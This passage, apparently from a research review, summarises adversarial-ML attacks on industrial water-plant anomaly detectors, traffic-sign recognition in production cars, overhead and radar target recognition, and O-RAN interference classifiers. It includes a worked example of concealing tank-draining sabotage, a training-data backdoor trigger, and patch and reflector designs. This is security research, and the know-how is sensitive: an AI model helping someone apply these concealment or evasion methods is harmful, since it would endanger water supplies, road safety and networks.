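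The calculation is also fast enough to do live. WADI produces a set of readings every second, and the black-box method needed about five milliseconds for each set. The white-box method averaged 0.6 seconds and would sometimes have been too late. On the physical WADI testbed, Erba and colleagues manipulated pumps and valves in five live attacks. The detector caught four of the attacks when they were not concealed, but concealment hid all five. However, the attacker in this test could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the interception instead of breaking into the network.

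Attackers can sometimes hide an attack without any calculation. In *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (ACSAC 2022), Erba and Tippenhauer tested six detectors of different designs against simple falsifications that required no knowledge of the plant or the detector. For every detector, at least one of these falsifications worked better than the earlier attacks, which were designed to fool neural networks.

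### Draining Tank 7

In the town simulated in BATADAL, a controller called PLC9 measures the water level in Tank 7. It sends the level to another controller, PLC5, which switches pumps PU10 and PU11 on and off to keep the tank filled. Suppose an attacker wants to empty the tank without anyone noticing.

The attacker first raises the water level reported in PLC9's message to PLC5. PLC5 turns the pumps off, as it would for a full tank. The town goes on using water, so Tank 7 drains and neighbouring Tank 6 begins to run low. The SCADA system still receives true readings, which show two low tanks and two idle pumps. The detector reconstructs these readings poorly because the pumps normally run when Tank 7 is low.

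The attacker then alters the messages sent to the SCADA system. The white-box method starts with the reading that has the largest gap, tries values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the score is still above the threshold, the method repeats these steps with whichever reading now has the largest gap. The table shows this process for a detector with 39 readings and a threshold of 0.0024, as in a later study of the same town. The gaps in the table are invented.

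| | True readings | Tank 7 falsified | Tanks 7 and 6 falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for Tank 7's level | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gap for Tank 6's level | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gap for each pump's status | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum of squared gaps for the other 35 readings | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Score | 0.0090 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 |
| Alarm | Yes | Yes | No |

Falsifying two of the 39 readings is enough to hide this attack. The attacker can leave the pump readings unchanged, because idle pumps are consistent with two full tanks. The operator sees normal tank levels, idle pumps and no alarm while the tanks are emptying.

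The attacker has to repeat the calculation for each new set of readings, and the calculation gets harder with time. A tank that stays full for a day while the town draws water from it is suspicious, so the false level must eventually fall and the false readings must show the pumps starting. If Tank 6 reports through a different PLC, an attacker who controls only PLC9 could get no further than the middle column, and the alarm would still sound.

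### Where the attacker has to be

Most researchers add the false values to a recorded dataset, which in effect gives the attacker instant access to every reading in the plant. Erba, Murillo and colleagues presented *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* at an ACM workshop on industrial control system security in October 2024. They asked what an intruder in a real network could do, and distinguished three positions.

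An intruder in the site's operations network, above the SCADA system, can intercept all the traffic and falsify any reading. Full replay and the versions of the attack that alter every reading require this position. An intruder in the supervisory area of one part of the plant can change data arriving from the PLCs below and from other areas. An intruder at a single PLC can falsify only the readings that leave it.

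Erba and colleagues then reviewed nine published methods. Two require recordings of the plant under attack, which are hard to collect without setting off the alarm. Two others alter a whole sequence of readings, including some the plant has already stored by the time the attacker knows what to hide. Another depends on predicting exactly how the plant will respond to sabotage. The reviewers saw no particular obstacle to the remaining four, provided the attacker has the knowledge each one assumes. Three of those four came from Erba's own research group, so an independent review would be useful.

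They also ran 25 concealment attempts in software that combines a simulation of the town's water with an emulated industrial network. In one scenario, the draining of Tank 7, concealment was much less effective than in the invented example. When the attacker switched the pumps off directly through PLC5, the detector's recall was 0.86 without concealment. Replaying old values for Tank 7's level lowered it only to 0.85, and applying the black-box method to all the readings lowered it to 0.81. When the attacker instead deceived PLC5 with a false level, recall was 1.00 without concealment, 0.85 with replay and 0.80 with the black-box method.

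In four of the 25 attempts, concealment raised the detector's recall by between 0.07 and 0.12. The largest relative drop in recall, from 0.25 to 0.05, was partly accidental. While hiding an overflow of Tank 2, the attacker replayed whole network packets, which caused errors in the communication software and left some readings frozen at old values. The black-box method did not bring recall as low.

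In 2020 the black-box method had lowered recall on BATADAL from 0.60 to 0.14. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later study used fewer kinds of physical attack, varied the tank levels, water demand and network delays from week to week, and was not designed to measure the detector's robustness. Even so, the later result is a reason to treat figures from edited recordings as upper limits on an attack's effect. The network errors might also reveal the attacker to a defender who monitors the traffic as well as the readings.

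### A backdoor made of pump settings

All these attackers have to calculate or replay false readings during the sabotage. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, a paper at the ACM Cyber-Physical System Security Workshop, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who instead prepares the concealment while the detector is being trained. This attacker might be an insider or the outside company that trains the detector.

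The trigger is a combination of pump and valve settings that never occurs in normal operation. BATADAL has 12 such settings, each on or off, which gives 4,096 combinations, and 4,008 of them never appear in the training data. The attacker chooses one of these, writes it into 2% to 20% of the normal training records, and leaves the sensor readings in those records unchanged. The autoencoder learns to accept the combination alongside many different readings. During the sabotage, the attacker reports that combination to the detector, whatever the pumps and valves are doing.

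On a test set that Walita and colleagues assembled themselves, the best backdoor cut the detector's recall, the share of attack records it caught, from 0.999 to an average of 0.522. This fall of 0.477 is the study's headline figure. On the 14 BATADAL attacks, average recall fell from 0.58 to 0.19 with the best settings for each attack. The backdoor hid two of these attacks completely but barely hid two others, for which recall fell from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83. An attacker who could falsify the settings from only one PLC did much worse, lowering average recall to 0.52.

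A buyer might notice the tampering from the drop in the detector's recall. On test data without the trigger, the best backdoor lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.47, so the detector missed attacks that a clean model would have caught. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which Walita and colleagues consider minor. A plant could also keep a list of the 88 combinations that do occur and check each report against it. This would expose the trigger, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever staff used a new but legitimate combination. Walita and colleagues did not test this defence.

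They also examined an earlier poisoning method, by Kravchik and colleagues, in which the attacker trains the detector to accept the readings that one act of sabotage will produce. The attacker has to know those readings in advance, which is difficult. Among seven SWaT attacks, poisoning the detector to hide one attack also hid another in 26 of 42 pairings and failed entirely in the other 16.

### Watching the pumps' electricity

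A running pump uses power, so its voltage and current can be used to check what the programmable logic controller (PLC) reports. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues tested detectors built on this idea in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Electronics, 2025). Their testbed simulates a plant that adds chlorine to drinking water, with an emulated Siemens PLC and hot water in place of the chlorine.

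These detectors, unlike the autoencoders, learn from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Moradpoor and colleagues used 120,000 records, half of them from attacks, a far higher share than any real plant would record. They started with eight measurements, four of them electrical, and removed those that seemed redundant. This left the temperature, the tank level, one flow rate and one pump's voltage, so the detector they attacked was only partly based on energy data.

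The poisoning attacks swapped the labels "normal" and "attack" in the training data. When the records were chosen at random, performance didn't drop until about half the labels had been swapped. When the records furthest from the boundary between the two classes were chosen, performance began to drop sooner, and recall fell faster than accuracy, meaning that the detector missed more and more attacks. The evasion attacks used the fast gradient sign method with an ε of up to 0.3, which changes a reading by up to 30% of its range. The neural network's score for separating attacks from normal operation fell from 0.99 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score of logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, fell more quickly.

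The main attraction of energy readings is that a plant could take them with separate meters on a separate network, which an intruder in the control system might be unable to reach. These tests did not examine this possibility, because Moradpoor and colleagues let the attacker alter the voltage as freely as the water readings. They also did not require the false readings to be physically consistent with one another, and they left tests on a physical plant to future work.

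### Sabotage too slight to notice

An attacker can also avoid the alarm by keeping the disturbance small. In the 2026 preprint *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to introduce small, well-timed delays into the control of a physical testbed that mixes liquids. The delays spoil the product and wear out the valves and pumps. The program also learns to stay below the alarm thresholds of neural-network detectors, so this attack both uses AI and targets it.

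Against five such detectors, the attack reduced recall by 17 to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about their internals, by 29 to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. The result again depended mostly on how much the attacker knew. The tests used live industrial equipment, in a field that relies heavily on recordings. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to processes such as dosing and filtration, where tanks and natural variation mask small delays. They did not test it on detectors that compare readings with fixed physical rules.

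## Road transport: altered traffic signs tested on cars on sale

Researchers can rent a car to test an attack, whereas attacking a water plant's detector usually requires recordings or a testbed. Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, which finds road signs in images from a camera behind the windscreen and displays them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this feature in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They tested cars from four leading brands against published attacks and reported the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper from the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

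The recognition system relies on an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The system detects a stop sign when the sign's score passes a threshold. In a hiding attack, stickers on a real sign keep its score below the threshold, so the car misses the sign. In an appearing attack, a poster that people would not take for a road sign scores above the threshold, so the car detects a sign that does not exist.

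Both are evasion attacks, but the attacker changes an object in the street instead of the data inside the car. The printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. The attacker's program therefore pastes the pattern into many road photographs at random sizes and angles, and uses the gradient to improve the pattern's average success across them.

### Thirty combinations on a rooftop

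Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), the three published hiding attacks that had already worked outdoors against models other than the ones they were built on. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE succeeded about as often as the papers had reported, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the reported 60.5%.

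The attacker in these tests knows nothing about the car's software, so all the attacks on the cars were transfer attacks, meaning they were built on a substitute model. Wang and colleagues built each of the three attacks twice, once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, both widely used object detectors. This produced six attacks, which makes 30 combinations across the five functions.

For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in bright afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a 25 mph speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

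In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on all three drives. The other two combinations both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. That car missed the sign on all three drives when the sign carried the RP2 stickers built on Faster R-CNN or the SIB stickers built on YOLO v5, but detected it when it carried any of the other four sets. FTE failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial model.

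The overall success rate was therefore 2 in 30, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. Wang and colleagues compare the 6.67% directly with the 51.6%, but the papers' rates measure how often a detector missed the sign in images taken at various distances, while the 6.67% is the share of combinations in which a car failed to display the sign.

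Some of the gap may also come from the rebuilt attacks or from the choice of targets. Wang and colleagues' version of FTE hid the sign in an average of 35.7% of images across six research models, compared with 89.8% in the original paper.

Each combination was driven only three times, so an attack that worked 40% of the time would still fail every drive in about one case in five. Since all 84 drives failed, it is unlikely that many of the 28 combinations were that effective, but one or two might have been. More drives would have taken so long that the light changed, which strongly affects these attacks.

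Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high, because they counted the sales of all five brands although they tested only four, and they assumed that one model represents everything its brand sells. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, the share drops to about 19%.

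### A sign that stays in memory

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot. In every run, even after 60 seconds, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one image to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it.

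These cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they have passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign if it detects it even once. The same design helps an appearing attack, since the car needs to detect the false sign only once.

The table sets the results of the two experiments side by side.

| Function | Hiding attacks that worked, out of six | Sign still in memory after 60 seconds |
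|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Memory can explain only part of the results at most. All six attacks failed on Car 1, even though the sign was no longer in its memory at the first check, at 20 seconds. Two attacks hid stop signs from Car 2, which did keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor". Differences between the cars' detectors may matter as much, but the manufacturers do not publish how the detectors work.

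### Why hiding is harder than appearing

Suppose a car has n separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign. At each one the attack fools the detector with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed at all n moments, so its chance of success is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its chance of success is therefore

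1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 detection moments, a hiding attack that fools the detector 90% of the time succeeds against the whole system only 12% of the time, while an appearing attack that fools the detector 10% of the time succeeds 88% of the time.

| Chance of fooling the detector at one moment | Hiding, 5 moments | Hiding, 20 moments | Appearing, 5 moments | Appearing, 20 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
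| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker needs a chance of success at each moment, p, of about 96.6% to have an even chance of hiding a sign through all 20 moments, but only 3.4% to have an even chance of making one appear in at least one of them.

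Successive images from a real camera show the same stickers in much the same light, so they are not independent. In the extreme case, an attack that works at one moment works at all of them, and both kinds of attack succeed with probability p regardless of the number of moments. The true figures probably lie between p and the results of the formulas.

Wang and colleagues' own measures also multiply probabilities, but they let the attack's strength vary with distance. They divide the approach to the sign into k stretches and measure the share of images in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₖ. Their score for a hiding attack, with the symbols changed to match those above, is

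(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)^(n/k), where n = d / (v × t)

d is the distance at which the detector normally first finds the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. For an appearing attack, they replace each f with 1 − f and subtract the result from 1. If the attack is equally strong at every distance, the two scores reduce to pⁿ and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly over just one part of the car's approach to the sign. In a white-box test, RP2 hid a stop sign in every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate over six distance ranges was 56.8%. The product of the six rates is 0.0065, so the score with three moments is the square root of 0.0065, or 8%. Wang and colleagues got 6.6% by averaging over a range of speeds and storage times.

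They also scored the SIB paper's hiding and appearing attacks. In the transfer setting, the hiding attack scored 12.4% and the appearing attack 64.2%. The hiding attack had looked stronger when judged by the share of images alone.

The number of moments is uncertain. Wang and colleagues use two to five in their examples, because a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars stored it when it was shown for one second. They did not test shorter displays, so the true storage time may be shorter. If a car needed only a fifth of a second, a sign in view for four seconds would allow twenty moments.

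The formula for n also suggests that the rooftop test made it harder for an attack to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than four at 30. If the car needs one second to store a sign and p is 90%, a hiding attack would succeed about 10% of the time at 5 miles per hour and 66% at 30. The 6.67% figure might therefore be too low for ordinary roads.

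### From a fooled model to a wrong turn

Displaying a sign is only one step between a camera image and the car's movement. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, presented at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision, the same research group had already tested attacks that hide signs from detectors on a complete driving system in simulation (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The group filmed printed stop signs outdoors to measure how often each attack worked at each distance, and fed those rates into the simulator. The attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

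The attacks were weakest just before the car had to brake. At 30 miles per hour, it needed about 15 metres to brake. One version of SIB worked well at distances over 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images. The tracking software therefore picked up the sign in time for the car to brake.

Attackers can reduce the protection that this gap between model and vehicle provides. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the size of the stop sign in the image, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong measure, a mistake that an attacker could avoid by reading the 2023 paper.

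How much the rest of the vehicle protects against an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. In the preprint *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns in the path of three publicly available driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They had white-box knowledge of the neural networks but not of the software around them. Patterns designed to make the car stop worked against all three programs.

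Patterns designed to steer the car off course changed the path that the network proposed, but they failed because the steering controller or a rule based on satellite positioning overrode that path. With one program, the car left its lane only after the researchers switched off the rule. The researchers calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in their simulated town.

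An attack's success rate against a model tested outside its system is therefore a poor guide to the danger. For a car that stores signs, it tends to overstate the danger of hiding attacks and understate that of appearing attacks. Success rates against the water detectors call for the same caution, since a single alarm may be enough to alert an operator even when recall is low.

Some researchers have changed their methods in response. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a preprint, cites the 2023 result as a central reason for testing attacks on hardware that drives. Others still report results for models alone. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, reports that patterns projected in near-infrared light, which people cannot see, had high success rates against 12 sign-reading models at distances of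 up to 20 metres.

### False signs on the dashboard

The rooftop tests covered only hiding attacks. Two of the same researchers later helped test appearing attacks on cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a preprint from November 2025. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertising, and adjusted each picture until a substitute model, again YOLO v5, detected it as a road sign.

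The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each arrangement. They wanted one car to display a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour and the other a "Children Crossing" warning. The posters produced the intended display 97% of the time. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that an earlier detection could not be counted again.

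This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but it does not isolate the effect of memory. Ma and colleagues used a newer method, different signs and possibly different cars, and they ran no hiding attack for comparison. They also tested only two cars and two kinds of sign.

People would probably notice something odd about the pictures. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took them for the real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

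In the tests on cars, an attack counted as a success if it only made a symbol appear on a screen. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in simulation, and their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older versions of the attack never made it stop. The version from the SIB paper worked only at close range, which left the car too little time to react. The formula for appearing attacks therefore suits a display with a long memory better than it suits driving software that must detect a sign early or for some time.

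A preprint by Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Deception*, supports this. They hid a false stop sign in a picture of a red flower and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, although the picture pushed the detector towards reporting a stop sign. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture had no effect while they stood still, but when they walked along with the car and stayed in its view, it came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

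Appearing attacks also work better than hiding attacks in bright light. In *The Fluorescent Veil*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) painted signs with a fluorescent ink that shows only under an ultraviolet lamp. Their appearing attacks worked in clear daylight. Their hiding attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time at night but did poorly above 2,000 lux, less than a tenth of the 25,000 to 30,000 lux on the rooftop. Outdoors, they tested mainly the recognition model, so it is still unclear how a whole car would respond.

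A car keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it, so a defence against hiding attacks has to work only once during the approach, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work every time. Ma and colleagues tried three programs that search images for suspicious patches. NutNet stopped the most attacks but let 44% through, and it cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

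## Defence: misleading the recognition of targets and radio signals

Drones and satellites produce images faster than analysts can study them, so armed forces are turning to object detectors to pick out aircraft and vehicles. Cars use the same type of model to find road signs, but a car's camera photographs a sign from a few metres away, while a drone may photograph a parked aircraft from more than 100 metres up, and a satellite from hundreds of kilometres. An attacker may want to hide a real target or make the detector report one that does not exist.

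The software first cuts a large image into tiles, because each target fills so little of it. The detector gives each box it draws a label, such as "cargo plane", and an objectness score, which measures how likely the box is to contain any object. An attack that lowers this score hides the target, whatever its label would have been.

Distance limits how much detail of an attacker's printed patch appears in a satellite image. In xView, a public satellite dataset that two US defence agencies assembled, each pixel covers a square of ground 0.3 metres wide. An aircraft 15 metres long therefore spans 50 pixels, and a printed patch 3 metres wide spans only 10. Each pixel records roughly the average colour of its square, so any detail finer than 0.3 metres disappears. A pattern designed at 160 by 160 pixels has 25,600 pixels, but the 3-metre patch has only 100 in the satellite image. The attacker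 can print a larger patch, but people will notice it more easily.

### A pattern for all angles and weathers

As with the stickers on road signs, the attacker optimises the patch for its average effect over many viewing conditions. This method is called expectation over transformation:

P* = arg max E[L(f(t(x, P)), y)]

Here x is a photograph, P is the patch, and t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness. The detector is f, the correct answer is y, and L is again the loss. E is the average over all the transformations, and P* is the patch that makes this average largest.

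Suppose patch A causes a loss of 9 at noon but 0 in the morning and evening, while patch B causes a loss of 4 at all three times. A averages 3 and B averages 4, so the program selects B, although A is better at noon.

The patch must also survive printing. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a preprint, had their program minimise the sum of three terms:

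highest objectness score + 0.01 × unprintable colour + 2.5 × roughness

The second term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur.

### Model aircraft on printed backgrounds

A patch that covers an aircraft interferes with the aircraft's use, and a small one may be invisible from above. Lian, Wang and colleagues therefore optimised patterns for the background around the aircraft and left the aircraft untouched (*CBA*, IEEE Transactions on Geoscience and Remote Sensing, 2023). They printed the patterns on an office laser printer and tested them with 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400.

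They trained 20 detectors and built a pattern on each. They measured each detector's average confidence in the 18 aircraft, counting any confidence below 0.2 as zero. When they used each pattern against the detector they had built it on, at least ten of the 20 detectors found no aircraft. The table gives the results for six detectors, and lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Detector under attack | No pattern | Pattern built on the same detector | Pattern built on YOLOv5n | Pattern built on YOLOv2 |
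|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.206 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.861 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.014 | 0.202 | 0.879 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.677 |
| YOLOv5m | 0.904 | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.892 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0.728 |

The last two columns show transfer attacks. A pattern built on the small, freely available detector YOLOv5n worked against almost every detector, while one built on the older YOLOv2 barely affected several of them. Full knowledge of the target did not always help. VarifocalNet detected no aircraft with the YOLOv5n pattern but still detected some with the pattern built on VarifocalNet itself. Lian and colleagues state that no detector's average confidence exceeded 0.208 in the transfer attack, but this omits YOLOv5m, which reached 0.391.

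The patch's pattern seems to matter more than the clutter the patch adds to the image. When Lian and colleagues put patches from an earlier method in the same place and at the same size, those patches hardly changed the detector's output.

These were laboratory tests, and their small scale makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. At 1:400, a sheet of A4 paper represents an area of 84 by 119 metres. A real air force would have to lay a printed surface at least as large as each aircraft and keep it clean and flat, and it would have to rely on haze not altering the colours. Woo and Lee describe two later studies in the same journal that deal with parts of this problem. Chen and colleagues reduced the visual mismatch between the digital patch and its printed form, while Li and colleagues looked for background patches that balance a strong effect against a small area.

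### A Jeep in the desert

The most sobering field test comes from an older preprint from the RAND Corporation, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The team hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert. They attached printed patches 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The patches were meant to cause many false detections within their own borders and suppress the detection of real objects nearby.

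The patches had worked in computer tests. For a detector trained on aerial photographs of cars, a small patch lowered the accuracy score from 0.45 to 0.19 and a large one lowered it to zero. Random patterns of the same sizes lowered it only to 0.40 and 0.27. The researchers filmed 22 sequences in the desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, even though they had built the patches using the same models they were attacking.

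Close-up phone pictures of the printed patterns still produced false detections, so printing had not destroyed them. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale caused the failure. A 160-pixel pattern designed for satellite images at 0.3 metres per pixel corresponds to a patch 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the one they printed. The patterns were also extremely sensitive to size. In a digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

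They conclude that adversarial examples "do not pose a serious threat" to overhead detectors with current methods. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one site and one vehicle. They also trained their models with limited resources, judged some of the results by eye, and used random transformations for only one of their eight patches, where the transformations did not help.

Other tests with real cars gave different results. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) called such attacks a realistic threat but noted that their effect varied with light, weather, season and distance. Woo and Lee used a similar design. In edited images, their best patches were strips placed around the car, which reduced the objectness score by 85.5%. Outdoors, a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better than the strips, lowering the score to roughly 20 to 34%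 of its normal level. The strips were only 20 centimetres wide, little more than one pixel in the kind of aerial photographs used to train the detector. Adding simulated weather to the optimisation did not reliably improve the patches.

These results conflict with the RAND test less than they seem to. Woo and Lee tailored the patch to a car's roof and to one known detector, and measured a drop in the detector's score, whereas the RAND team applied patterns designed at one scale to footage at another. A patch can evidently hide a vehicle when the attacker can predict how large the vehicle will appear in the image, but this is much harder when the attacker does not know what will fly over or how high.

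### Metal beside a tank

Printed colours do not work against radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. The image is bright where metal edges and corners reflect the pulses back, and the same vehicle looks different from each side. A recognition model then classifies each target by type.

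Because an attacker on the ground can't edit the radar's pixels, *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) proposes placing a few reflecting objects near the target vehicle. A program simulates their echoes and chooses their shapes, sizes, positions and orientations so that the model misidentifies the vehicle. The approach builds on work such as *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), which found that defences designed for pixel changes did almost nothing against added reflectors.

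The success rate of these attacks depends on the data the attacker can use to develop them. A foreign army would rarely have real radar images of the right vehicles from the right sensor, but it could generate synthetic ones. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), published in the ISPRS Journal of Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing, tested attacks built with synthetic images on models that recognise targets in real measurements. With three added reflectors, the average attack success rate against three models was 26.25%. A technique for improving transfer raised it to 35.25%.

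Attackers seem to do better when they have full knowledge of the model. In the preprint *SAIPAS* (2025), four reflectors fooled a recognition network called AConvNet 69.1% of the time across a continuous range of viewing angles. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much full knowledge helps.

All these studies tested the reflectors only in simulation, in some cases combined with recorded radar data. An attacker in the field would have to aim real metal corner reflectors to within some tolerance, on uneven ground, and might not know the radar's flight path.

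### Hiding a jammer from a mobile network

A radio receiver measures the incoming wave many times a second, each time recording two numbers that together give the wave's strength and phase. Software can turn these numbers into a spectrogram, a picture that plots frequency against time and shows power as brightness. A neural network then classifies the pictures much as it would classify photographs. Researchers have trained such networks to recognise individual transmitters, types of signal and jamming.

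The tests closest to real use concern civilian mobile networks. The open radio access network (O-RAN) design lets operators run applications from outside suppliers on the controller that manages their base stations. The fastest of these applications, called xApps, read measurements from a shared database and must respond within 10 milliseconds to a second. One experimental xApp looks for interference so that the base station can react to it.

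*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, IEEE Global Communications Conference, 2023) describes an attack on such an application by a second, malicious xApp that altered the pictures in the database. The simulated base station was programmed to hop to another frequency when the classifier reported a steady jamming signal, to use a more robust way of coding data when it reported a sweeping one, and to do nothing when it reported none. A wrong classification therefore led to the wrong response. Projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.04 lowered the classifier's accuracy on simulated signals from 99.9% to zero.

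In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (ACM WiSec, 2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues moved the experiment to a laboratory network with real radio transmissions. They built one classifier that used spectrograms and another that used performance figures such as data rates. With an ε of 0.1, the attack cut the first classifier's accuracy from 98% to 0% and the second's from 97.9% to 3.7%. The classifiers had only two possible answers, interference or none, so guessing would have been right about half the time, while an accuracy of 0% means that the attacker could reverse every answer.

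Both studies assumed that the attacker had inside knowledge. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025, Proceedings of the ACM on Networking) drops that assumption. Its attacker trains a copy of the model on the model's recorded inputs and outputs. Since there may be no time to calculate a separate change for each new input, the attacker uses the copy to prepare one change in advance that works on many inputs. Another version of the attack pushes the model towards whichever wrong output harms the network most.

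Gajjar and colleagues tested the attack on an interference classifier in a radio testbed and on a power-saving application in a commercial emulator. It worked about as well as the white-box attacks. It also worked against distillation, a defence in which a second network learns from the softened outputs of a first. Chiejina and colleagues had reported that distillation restored their classifiers' accuracy to 96% and 98.3%. Vijay Shah took part in all three O-RAN studies, so the group broke a defence it had earlier recommended.

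The attacker's main obstacle is getting access. O-RAN requires signed software, certificates and limits on what each application may read or change. Gajjar and colleagues reply that these checks happen mostly at installation, that a harmful function can stay dormant until later, and that an operator may carelessly let an application write data it only needs to read. These arguments make the attack plausible for a malicious supplier. They apply much less to an enemy jammer on a battlefield, which can't edit a database and would have to send a waveform that still had the right shape after travelling through the air.

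### What the official programmes released

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences and ways of testing them. DARPA (2021) announced the first public release of the programme's tools that December. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the tools include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which contains both attacks and defences; APRICOT, a dataset of photographed patches; and training materials. The RAND team used the toolbox to make its patches.

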